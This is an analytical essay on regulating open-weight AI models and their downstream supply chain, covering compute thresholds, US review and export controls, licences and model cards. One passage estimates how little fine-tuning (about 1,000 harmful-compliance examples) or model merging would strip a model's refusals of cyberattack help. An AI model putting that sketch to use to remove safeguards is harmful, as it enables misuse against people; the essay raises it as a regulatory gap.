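The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744. According to Your AI Reference, the core duties for general-purpose models did not change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. They also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

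SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Office's larger role mostly concerns companies that make both the model and the system. The office would supervise an assistant that Google builds on its own model. If a software company builds a clinic's chatbot on someone else's open model, a national authority would normally supervise it, and that authority may know little about the model.

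### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights, describe the model's structure and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it.

The Commission reads the licence condition strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large companies to ask permission. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's agreement.

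The Act is much more lenient about training data than the Open Source Initiative. A model under a permissive licence can qualify for the Act's exemption even if outsiders cannot build an equivalent. But the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, which is the information open-weight developers most often withhold.

The exemption disappears if a model has systemic risk. This makes sense, because publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it safer and cannot be undone. However, some of the duties fit open models poorly. A developer that cannot see how people use its model will miss many serious incidents, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

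The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly deals with the theft problem. Its security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, because stealing such a model would give a thief little that is not already freely available.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also become a provider, but the European Commission limits this to significant modifications, meaning those that use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet this threshold.

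For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The modifier would have to document its own training data, for instance, but not reconstruct what the original developer did. The test also applies to each modification separately, so a long chain of small changes by different people would apparently never meet it.

A downstream developer can become a provider without changing any weights. If the original developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes over the provider's duties. A small software company could easily overlook this, because it would have no reason to think its own work made it responsible for a foundation model.

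### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Biden had used the same figure in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

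California's law neither exempts open models nor discourages their release. A developer's framework must explain how the company secures its unreleased weights, so publishing weights is not a security failure. The law also does not count harm from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, but other foundation models, such as a competitor's chatbot, do not qualify as sources.

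New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The two laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Universities doing academic research are exempt. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

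The version New York's legislature first passed also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Distilled models can be capable despite using much less computation. The final version dropped that provision. In both states, developers count only the computation they used themselves, so a volunteer who fine-tunes someone else's very large model is not covered.

Either law could still face a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation.

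### China's rules for public services

China's main rules in this area are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They have no compute threshold. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use a model without offering such a service.

A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Its provider is responsible for what the model produces, including political content that the government forbids. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

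Publishing weights alone does not seem to count as offering a service to the public. Z.ai has to follow the Measures when it runs a chatbot for Chinese users, but the Measures have little bearing on an American who downloads GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face. Within China, a small company that offers its own version of an open model to the public has duties regardless of the model's size. In that respect, China's rules reach further down the supply chain than California's, although much of their purpose is to control speech.

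### How four example models fare

The usual estimate of training computation, six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, shows how differently these thresholds apply. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models the formula includes only the active weights.

| Example | Operations | EU AI Act | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
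| 7 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | Below the general-purpose threshold | Not covered |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with the open-source exemption available | Not covered |
| 100 billion active weights, 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk, with no exemption | Not covered |
| The 70-billion model, fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ extra | Fine-tuner does not become a provider | Not covered |

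The 100-billion model would need more than five times as much training computation to reach the American threshold. In China, all four models could be subject to the Measures if someone offered them to the public. The formula is only approximate, and it leaves out some computation that the Commission counts, such as generating artificial training data. The 7-billion model is only slightly below the EU's first threshold, so the Commission's count could put it over.

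The limit, a third of the original computation, is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 5,000 times what the fine-tuning used. To reach it, the fine-tuner would have to train on 5 trillion tokens instead of 1 billion. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, could train on the 1 billion tokens in about a day and a half.

Removing a model's refusals can take far less computation. For example, someone could train the 70-billion-parameter model three times on 1,000 examples of a model agreeing to harmful requests, each 500 tokens long. That is 1.5 million tokens and about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a three-millionth of the EU's limit. Merging two models takes almost no training. Either change could make a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks start helping, and the person who made the change would not become the model's provider.

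The test can also be too broad. A research group that continued the model's training on 5 trillion tokens of under-represented languages could become a provider even if the model became no more dangerous.

Rules about use can still cover small changes to a model. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the EU's July 2026 amendments prohibit two more practices from 2 December. The bans target AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, whatever the size of the model. But they apply to systems, and it is less clear that a file of adapted weights alone, posted on a model hub, counts as one.

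### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are easy to apply. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, so it can tell which duties it will have. Regulators can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Nearly all universities and small companies fall below the limit and can tell that they do without legal advice.

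The amount of computation used to train a model is also related to its ability. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for controlling model weights in January 2025, it called computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie. This is fair for models trained around the same time with similar methods.

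The relationship between training compute and capability weakens as methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Distillation weakens the relationship further, because a small model can acquire abilities that another developer paid to create.

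Another objection is that many harms do not require a powerful model. The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million weights. A developer would have to train a model that small on about 41 trillion tokens for the EU to treat it as general-purpose, which hardly anyone would do.

The Commission can change the EU's thresholds, and a California agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year from 2027. Raising a threshold as the leading models advance keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it also ends oversight of models whose abilities were alarming a year or two earlier. If the threshold stays fixed, it gradually covers developers that cannot afford to comply.

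Thresholds are therefore a sensible way to decide which new models need close attention, provided regulators can add other models. They work poorly for judging modifications, because regulators can learn almost nothing from the amount of training about what happened to the model's safeguards.

### Federal review in the United States

The federal government has chosen to measure models' abilities directly, at least for hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, instructs officials to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are strong enough to be "covered frontier models".

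Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or distributing models.

A test of ability measures danger more directly than a count of operations, and it could identify a model that became better at hacking through extra training that took little computation. But a developer cannot run a classified test itself, so it may not know whether its model qualifies until the government tells it. The order's test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons would not qualify for that reason.

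Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. On 9 September, several groups asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The letter came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. Five weeks later, the framework was still secret and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

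MacCarthy reports that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by a new group called the Little Tech Association and by Nvidia, which profits when more people run their own models. He also considers the programme voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls.

If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, it is hard to defend, because the government would review models that developers can still withdraw after release and skip those they can't. CAISI did test Kimi K3, an open model, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, but Moonshot did not have to wait for the results or act on them.

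### The September accord

Six companies made a separate set of promises on 29 September, when their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

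The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies had agreed on some. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

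The accord covers some developers of open models. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, and Google and OpenAI have published some. An auditor could examine how those models were tested before release and the service that the company runs itself, but monitoring "during deployment" would not extend to copies on other people's machines. No Chinese developer signed. Nor did any model hub or specialist inference host, so the accord does not commit the organisations that could act after release. Giving them duties would require a different agreement or a law.

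### What export controls can still do after publication

Export controls can affect a developer that has signed no agreement and has no office in the United States, because they restrict what it can buy or rent. Khawam argues that these controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models even after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

American export rules do not apply to "published" software and technology, as the National Law Review explains, so published weights are not one of those chokepoints. The January 2025 control therefore covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and some models made by training a published one much further. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing this control. It formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues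 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The government can still restrict a closed model by sending its developer a letter, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that these restrictions helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed foreign customers that Washington had a "kill switch". R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, is generally wary of such controls, but its argument is plausible because a customer who loses a closed model without warning has good reason to choose one that nobody can switch off.

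It is less clear whether the government could stop an American developer from publishing weights. American courts have generally been hostile to licensing speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

Controls on chips have a firmer basis because chips are physical goods that few companies make. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

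Chinese developers could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. BIS (2026) says its November rule is meant to close that route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, to stop buyers there from passing the chips on.

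"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Data centres that work together count as one. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many would take about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter example and about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

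The November rule could therefore delay a successor to Kimi K3 if Moonshot depends on rented chips. It does not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. Nor does it cover a host in Singapore that runs K3 for local customers, because that host is not providing computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also does not prevent fine-tuning, because 760 H100s could finish the billion-token example in under half an hour, and a much smaller cluster would be enough.

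## What documents and licences carry down the supply chain

Laws and export controls seldom reach someone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a published model. Three documents largely determine what the next user knows about that model and may lawfully do with it: the model card, which describes the model; the acceptable use policy, which sets norms for its use; and the licence, which can be legally binding.

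Suppose a model often gives wrong advice about drug doses. Its developer can warn people in the model card and ask them in a use policy not to use it to prescribe drugs. But ignoring that request breaks an agreement with the developer only if the policy is part of a licence or another contract. The model card, use policy and licence don't prevent anyone from running the model.

### What comes with the most popular models

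*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the developer supplied | Models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

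The figure for safety fields is probably too high. The researchers searched for safety information by keyword, and their list included ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "availability". A card that praised a model's coding capabilities could therefore count as covering information security.

Many safety sections in model documentation contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing what the developer tested. Developers also rarely report in a standard way whether another company's model wrote some of the training data or graded the answers. A model can acquire its refusal behaviour this way, so a downstream developer may not know where that behaviour came from or how far to trust it.

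Among the study's 500 models, the more popular ones were no better documented. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a model card contained. The developer mattered more: Meta and Google used more of these terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. All 500 models were popular, so the study could not compare them with obscure ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked at all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and found that only 67% had a card.

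### Why permissive licences conflict with use policies

In the 500-model sample, 61.4% of models had a permissive licence, most often Apache 2.0. That licence gives everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to use, modify and share the work. Anyone who passes the work on must meet conditions such as including the licence and marking any changes, but none of the conditions forbids harmful uses. A developer who chooses Apache 2.0 and then forbids surveillance in a separate policy is trying to withdraw permission the licence already gave. Chae and colleagues think the licence will often override the policy.

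Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a usage policy on its website. The model cards do not mention the policy, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Qwen accounts for 19.2% of the sample.

A separate policy may not bind anyone, even if no licence conflicts with it. A contract normally requires agreement, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A developer can make people accept the terms before downloading, but someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy may never see them.

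Other developers write the restrictions into the licence itself, as Meta does for Llama. *Economies of Open Intelligence* shows that downloads have been shifting from models whose licences allow any use to models whose licences include use policies. Putting the restrictions in the licence gives them a stronger legal basis, but it raises the question of whether anyone owns the weights.

An open-source licence permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid. Courts accept that copyright protects code, but copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights come from an automated training process. Chae and colleagues, citing the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the question. If they are right, people may not need the developer's permission to copy the weights, and the licence could bind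 only those who agreed to it as a contract.

### What happens to licences between dataset and application

A model's licence also depends on rights further up the chain. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label, and 1,656 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub use it. Its developers list 21 training datasets. The Apache label does not show that nine of these have no stated licence, or that three have licences that require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

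Four audits have followed licences from datasets to models on Hugging Face and then to applications on GitHub. Three come from one group at Queen's University in Canada: *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) and *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). The fourth, *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes from a separate team.

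| Audit | Sample | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links from models to applications | 35.5% in conflict |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing* | 4,077 models with permissive labels | 3.2% included both the licence text and a copyright notice |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label* | 232,270 chains from dataset to application | 4.2% of machine-learning licences survived the step from model to application |
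| Wang and colleagues | 68,778 chains, some without a dataset | 52% had at least one conflict |

Licences written for AI, such as Llama's, often forbid particular uses. *Don't Trust the Label* found that these licences survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of those from model to application. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 dropped its licence category. Permissive licences, by contrast, survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time.

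This doesn't mean that 96% of the applications broke the law. Many applications contain no weights, only an instruction to fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. An application's own code can also have a different licence from the model. But machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, and someone who reads only the application's licence will not learn which uses the model's developer forbids.

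Even permissive licences have conditions, and the *Permissive-Washing* audit shows that model developers rarely make them easy to meet. Only 4.2% of permissively labelled models included the full licence text (a figure unrelated to the 4.2% survival rate above), compared with 91.9% of applications. This is probably because developers conventionally add a licence file on GitHub but choose a label on Hugging Face. When a model did have both the licence text and a copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 linked applications reproduced the notice.

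The audits found that licence problems are common and that many developers use permissive labels regardless of the upstream terms, but they differ on how common the problems are. The 2025 audit found that only 0.4% of machine-learning licences carried over into applications, a tenth of the later audit's figure. The difference is weak evidence of improvement, because the later audit covered only models whose developers had declared their training data.

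The rate of conflict depends heavily on the rules researchers use. When the 2025 audit applied the European Commission's compatibility rules to the same step, the rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%, because those rules leave out many restrictions specific to AI. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted many missing licences as conflicts. It also counted an MIT-licensed application that used an Apache-licensed model as a conflict, although software developers routinely combine those two licences.

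Wang and colleagues also reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who confirmed 11, denied nine and had not replied about the other 40. Because the researchers had chosen problems that the developers could fix, the 52% figure is better evidence of unclear paperwork than of widespread lawbreaking.

The audits are largely limited to what developers disclose. *Don't Trust the Label* cites the *Permissive-Washing* audit, which found that 7.1% of Hugging Face models (136,890 of 1,922,385) declared their training data in August 2025. More, 29.6%, named a base model. The undocumented majority could have better or worse licensing than the audited models.

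### One model through two generations

Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its Hugging Face labels, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, list the base model, a dataset and the Llama 3 licence. Information could be lost if a volunteer compressed this model and uploaded the result with a short card and an Apache 2.0 label. The volunteer's version is hypothetical, but each omission in it is common.

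| | Meta's original | SuperNova-Lite's labels | The volunteer's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Meta is the known developer | Base model and one dataset | SuperNova-Lite, with no mention of Meta's model |
| Safety training | Meta's own account | Nothing | Nothing |
| Permitted uses | Licence with a use policy | Llama 3 licence | Apache 2.0, with no use policy |

In the first step, the labels still identify the model's origin and, mostly, its licence. The Llama 3 licence label appears to be slightly wrong, because Meta issued a separate licence for Llama 3.1. The main loss is information about safety training. A reader can follow the link to Meta's documents, but those describe the model before someone else trained it further, and the labels don't show whether the new version still refuses the same requests.

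In the second step, the restrictions on use disappear. The volunteer cannot grant the unrestricted rights that the Apache label implies, but a software company that finds this version has no obvious reason to doubt the label. It also sees no link to Meta's model, so if Meta announced a flaw, the company might not realise that its product was affected.

The compression method is usually missing too. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 repositories of compressed models and found that none recorded full technical details of how its files were made. Only 19 model cards named which release of llama.cpp, a widely used program, had done the compression. Without those details, an outsider cannot reliably repeat the process to check that a file came from the stated model.

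Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of one IBM Granite model over five generations. Across Hugging Face, they found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to derivative, while model cards become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

Even a careful reader may be unable to recover a model's missing history. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) had experts check the evidence of origin in 200 records. The experts could identify the model's family in 158 cases but a single parent in only 56. A hospital that knows only that its model belongs to the Llama family cannot tell which version's flaws the model may have inherited.

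### What the repairs would cost a two-person team

Better documentation most needs to reach small developers, such as two people who fine-tune an open model for a regional language in their spare time, but they have little time for it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Nearly two-thirds of the publishers who answered the question said time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully. Only about 5–7% of those invited took part, so the survey is a rough guide.

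Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for each new model. It records which other models influenced the new one, how the developer trained it for safety, and how it responds to harmful requests, including ones disguised as role-play or spread over several messages. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should update the card, and repeat the tests after a significant change.

The two developers could probably answer the questions about their own work in an hour or two. Testing would take far more work, especially if nobody had written safety tests in their language. They also could not answer questions about the base model if its developer had never answered them.

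By default, nobody would check the card. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, checks by model hubs and tests by the community. They also argue that selective disclosure would be harder if the card, policy and licence had to be consistent, but this is a weak safeguard because the same two people would write or choose all three.

A shorter form would be more realistic. Lu and colleagues propose a record with only seven fields, though they designed it to help libraries identify and preserve models rather than to assess safety. For a small team, the most useful minimum would be to record the exact base model, what the team changed, and whether it tested the result. "Not tested" would be acceptable, because it would at least warn the next developer.

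Attaching a standard acceptable use policy to a model would take almost no effort. Chae and colleagues suggest using Meta's policy for Llama 4 instead of writing a new one. Shared wording would make it easier to combine models, but it would also let one company's rules become the norm for thousands of unrelated projects. A model hub could remove a derivative that openly advertised a forbidden use, but it would not notice private misuse.

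Chae and colleagues would also rewrite Apache 2.0 for models. Their version makes the use policy part of the licence and lets the developer end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches it. It requires people who build on a model to put its name at the start of their own model's name. The naming rule is the best part, because it takes little effort to follow and anyone can check it, although names would become unwieldy after several generations.

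The rest of the licence would be harder to enforce. A two-person team is unlikely to sue anyone, and a licence cannot create ownership of weights if the law does not recognise it. The ban on certain uses would also prevent the licence from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. Unless developers changed their habits, they would probably drop the new licence from their applications as often as they drop existing machine-learning licences.

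Software could prevent some of the simpler mistakes. The 2025 audit included a prototype that recommends compatible licences. The prototype found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. A small team might be able to use such a tool in a few minutes. But the tool relies on the labels it is given, so it would not detect that the volunteer's Apache label was wrong.

Licensing errors in training data may be easier to correct at the source. In *Don't Trust the Label*, a tenth of the datasets without a stated licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on such data had a definite licence. Clarifying the rights to a few widely used datasets, such as ImageNet-1K and The Pile, would therefore do more than asking every small team to investigate separately.

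The most ambitious fix is a machine-readable list of a model's components, like the lists software companies keep of the code in their products. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX are standard formats that can record a model's datasets, parent models and licences. If someone found a flaw in a base model, a program could search these lists for models derived from it and alert their developers.

According to Jewitt and colleagues, nothing yet fills in these lists automatically. Filling them in by hand would take the two developers hours and leave many blanks, because the developers before them would have left no list to build on. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of publishers expected resistance to making SPDX 3.0 mandatory, and one compared tracking every source to trying "to count every grain of sand on a beach". The lists would take almost no effort if training software recorded the information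 as it ran, so large base developers and toolmakers would have to act first.

A program can easily check whether a list has blanks, but not whether its entries are true. The weights offer a partial check. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights to test whether one came from the other. Earlier research has found traces of a parent model that survive fine-tuning, merging and compression. Testing one claimed parent is much easier than mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face. If a hub ran the comparison, the two developers would have no extra work or expense. The tool's designers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, which is sensible when a wrong result could damage a volunteer's reputation.

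Such a tool could show that the volunteer's compressed model came from Llama, so users would know which licence to look up. Checking whether the model still refuses dangerous requests would require new tests.

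## How duties could be shared among small developers, hosts and deployers

Even with better records of where a model came from, somebody has to act when it goes wrong. Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) argues that each organisation should answer for the decisions it controls. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, and says he firmly supports open weights. He thinks the debate focuses too much on a developer's decision to release a model and too little on what other people decide afterwards.

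An AI agent that helps run a website might propose deleting an article. The people who built the site decide whether the agent may delete anything, whether an editor must approve the deletion first, and whether anyone can restore the article. If they decide badly, even a well-tested model can do damage.

### Who controls what

The table below applies Buytaert's principle to an open-weight model.

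| Organisation or person | What they know | What they can change or stop | Duty that would fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base developer | How it trained and tested the model, but not most of its users | The release, later versions and warnings | Test before release, accept fault reports and publish warnings |
| Fine-tuner | Its own data and purpose, and what the base developer disclosed | Its own changes, and whether to publish them | Name the exact base model, describe the changes and say whether it tested the result |
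| Model hub | Who uploads files, how often people download them, and what users report | Listings, labels and access | Scan files, show their origin, pass on warnings and act on reports |
| Inference host | Its customers and the models it runs for them | Which version runs, and who can use it | Name the version, pass on warnings and deal with abuse |
| Application builder | What the product is for, and which data and tools it uses | Permissions, human approval and the off switch | Test the product for its purpose and keep a way to turn it off |
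| User | Their own intentions, and what the product did | Their own use | Avoid deliberate misuse and report faults |

Duties to pass on information matter as much as duties to act, because the people who know about a problem are often not the ones who can act on it. A nurse might notice that a clinic's chatbot gives wrong advice but be unable to correct the model, while the inference host could stop the chatbot in seconds but wouldn't know that the advice was wrong.

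Buytaert's principle also seems to reward developers for giving up control, since it may imply that a company should answer for less once it can no longer correct or withdraw its model. But the company controlled the decision to publish, so it should answer for what it knew or could have tested at that point.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would. The second condition would be hard to meet whenever a similar model was available abroad.

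### Why a flaw in a base model is hard to repair

Drupal has a well-tried process for fixing security flaws. When someone reports one privately, a volunteer team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells website owners to upgrade. Owners can usually replace the faulty code without losing their site's content.

Fine-tuning makes this kind of repair much harder because it changes the same weights that the base developer needs to correct. A fine-tuner usually has to repeat its training and testing on the corrected base model. If it used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the changes in a separate file, it can try attaching that file to the corrected model. It still has to test the combination, because it trained the file to work with the old weights.

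In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover files that can run hidden code when loaded, hidden triggers in a model's structure, and unsafe operations while a model runs, but not wrong answers.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Number |
| --- | --- |
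| Software projects on GitHub | 5,040 |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419 |
| Software packages | 185 |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Its file format allows code to run when someone loads the model. Only four of the derivatives had moved to a safer format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so it is unknown whether those contain anything harmful.

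These figures are an imperfect guide to the danger. A project can mention a model without ever running it, and the most frequently mentioned model was one Hugging Face made for software testing. But Nguyen and colleagues could find derivatives only where publishers had named the base model, which most publishers on Hugging Face don't do.

Unsafe file formats are also among the easier flaws to fix, because a publisher can save the same weights in a different format. The slow response suggests that flaws requiring new training may take even longer to fix.

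Warnings also get lost. Suppose a warning about a flaw must pass from the base developer to a fine-tuner, then to someone who compressed the model, then to an application builder and finally to a clinic. If each handover succeeds 80% of the time, the clinic has a 41% chance of receiving the warning. If each succeeds half the time, the chance is about 6%. A shared list of warnings that the application builder could check directly would avoid most of these handovers. But no warning or recall can reach every copy, because some people keep copies offline and no one knows who they are.

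### Duties that grow with capability and reach

A hobbyist whose model has 50 users should not have the same duties as a company whose model runs in 500 hospitals. One way to share duties fairly is to scale them to what a model can do and how many people it affects. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar approach to release decisions, in which access becomes more open as evidence of safety grows.

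A small developer might only have to publish a short record of where its model came from and how it was changed. Once its model became popular, or a hospital began using it, the developer would also have to test it for that use and respond to fault reports. A model with dangerous abilities would need thorough testing even if few people used it.

A safe harbour, a legal protection from some kinds of liability for people who meet set conditions, could encourage small developers to take these steps. For example, a court could presume that a fine-tuner that completed the steps for developers of its size and acted promptly on warnings had taken reasonable care. The fine-tuner would lose this protection if it ignored a known fault or deliberately removed safeguards.

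If completing paperwork protected small developers from liability, they could stop thinking about safety, and an injured patient could be left with nobody to sue. The protection should therefore cover only faults that a small developer could not reasonably have found. The company that sold the product to the clinic would still be responsible for testing it.

Reach is also hard to measure because other people repackage popular models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that models without safeguards had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times each. A developer might see only a fraction of its model's users, so a hub would have to add up downloads across versions and tell the developer when its duties changed.

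The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposes a different kind of safe harbour in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026). It concerns antitrust law and the largest American laboratories, which want legal protection to cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

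This trade could give small fine-tuners better models to start from, though it would not protect them from being sued. American companies now publish open models irregularly, so smaller developers can't plan around them. A schedule would help these developers decide when to upgrade, and they would learn more from the evaluations about the models they build on.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, had already called the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since competitors allowed to discuss security could also use the meetings to protect their market. The Manhattan Institute's answer is to make the laboratories give the public something valuable in exchange. That works only if the exemption is narrow and a laboratory loses it when it stops publishing. Otherwise, a company whose models kept failing the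 evaluation could keep the exemption indefinitely without publishing anything.

### Duties for hubs and hosts

Placing duties on hubs and hosts is attractive because there are far fewer of them than developers. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) identified Hugging Face as a possible chokepoint for AI policy. Hugging Face had about 300,000 models at the time and now has more than three million.

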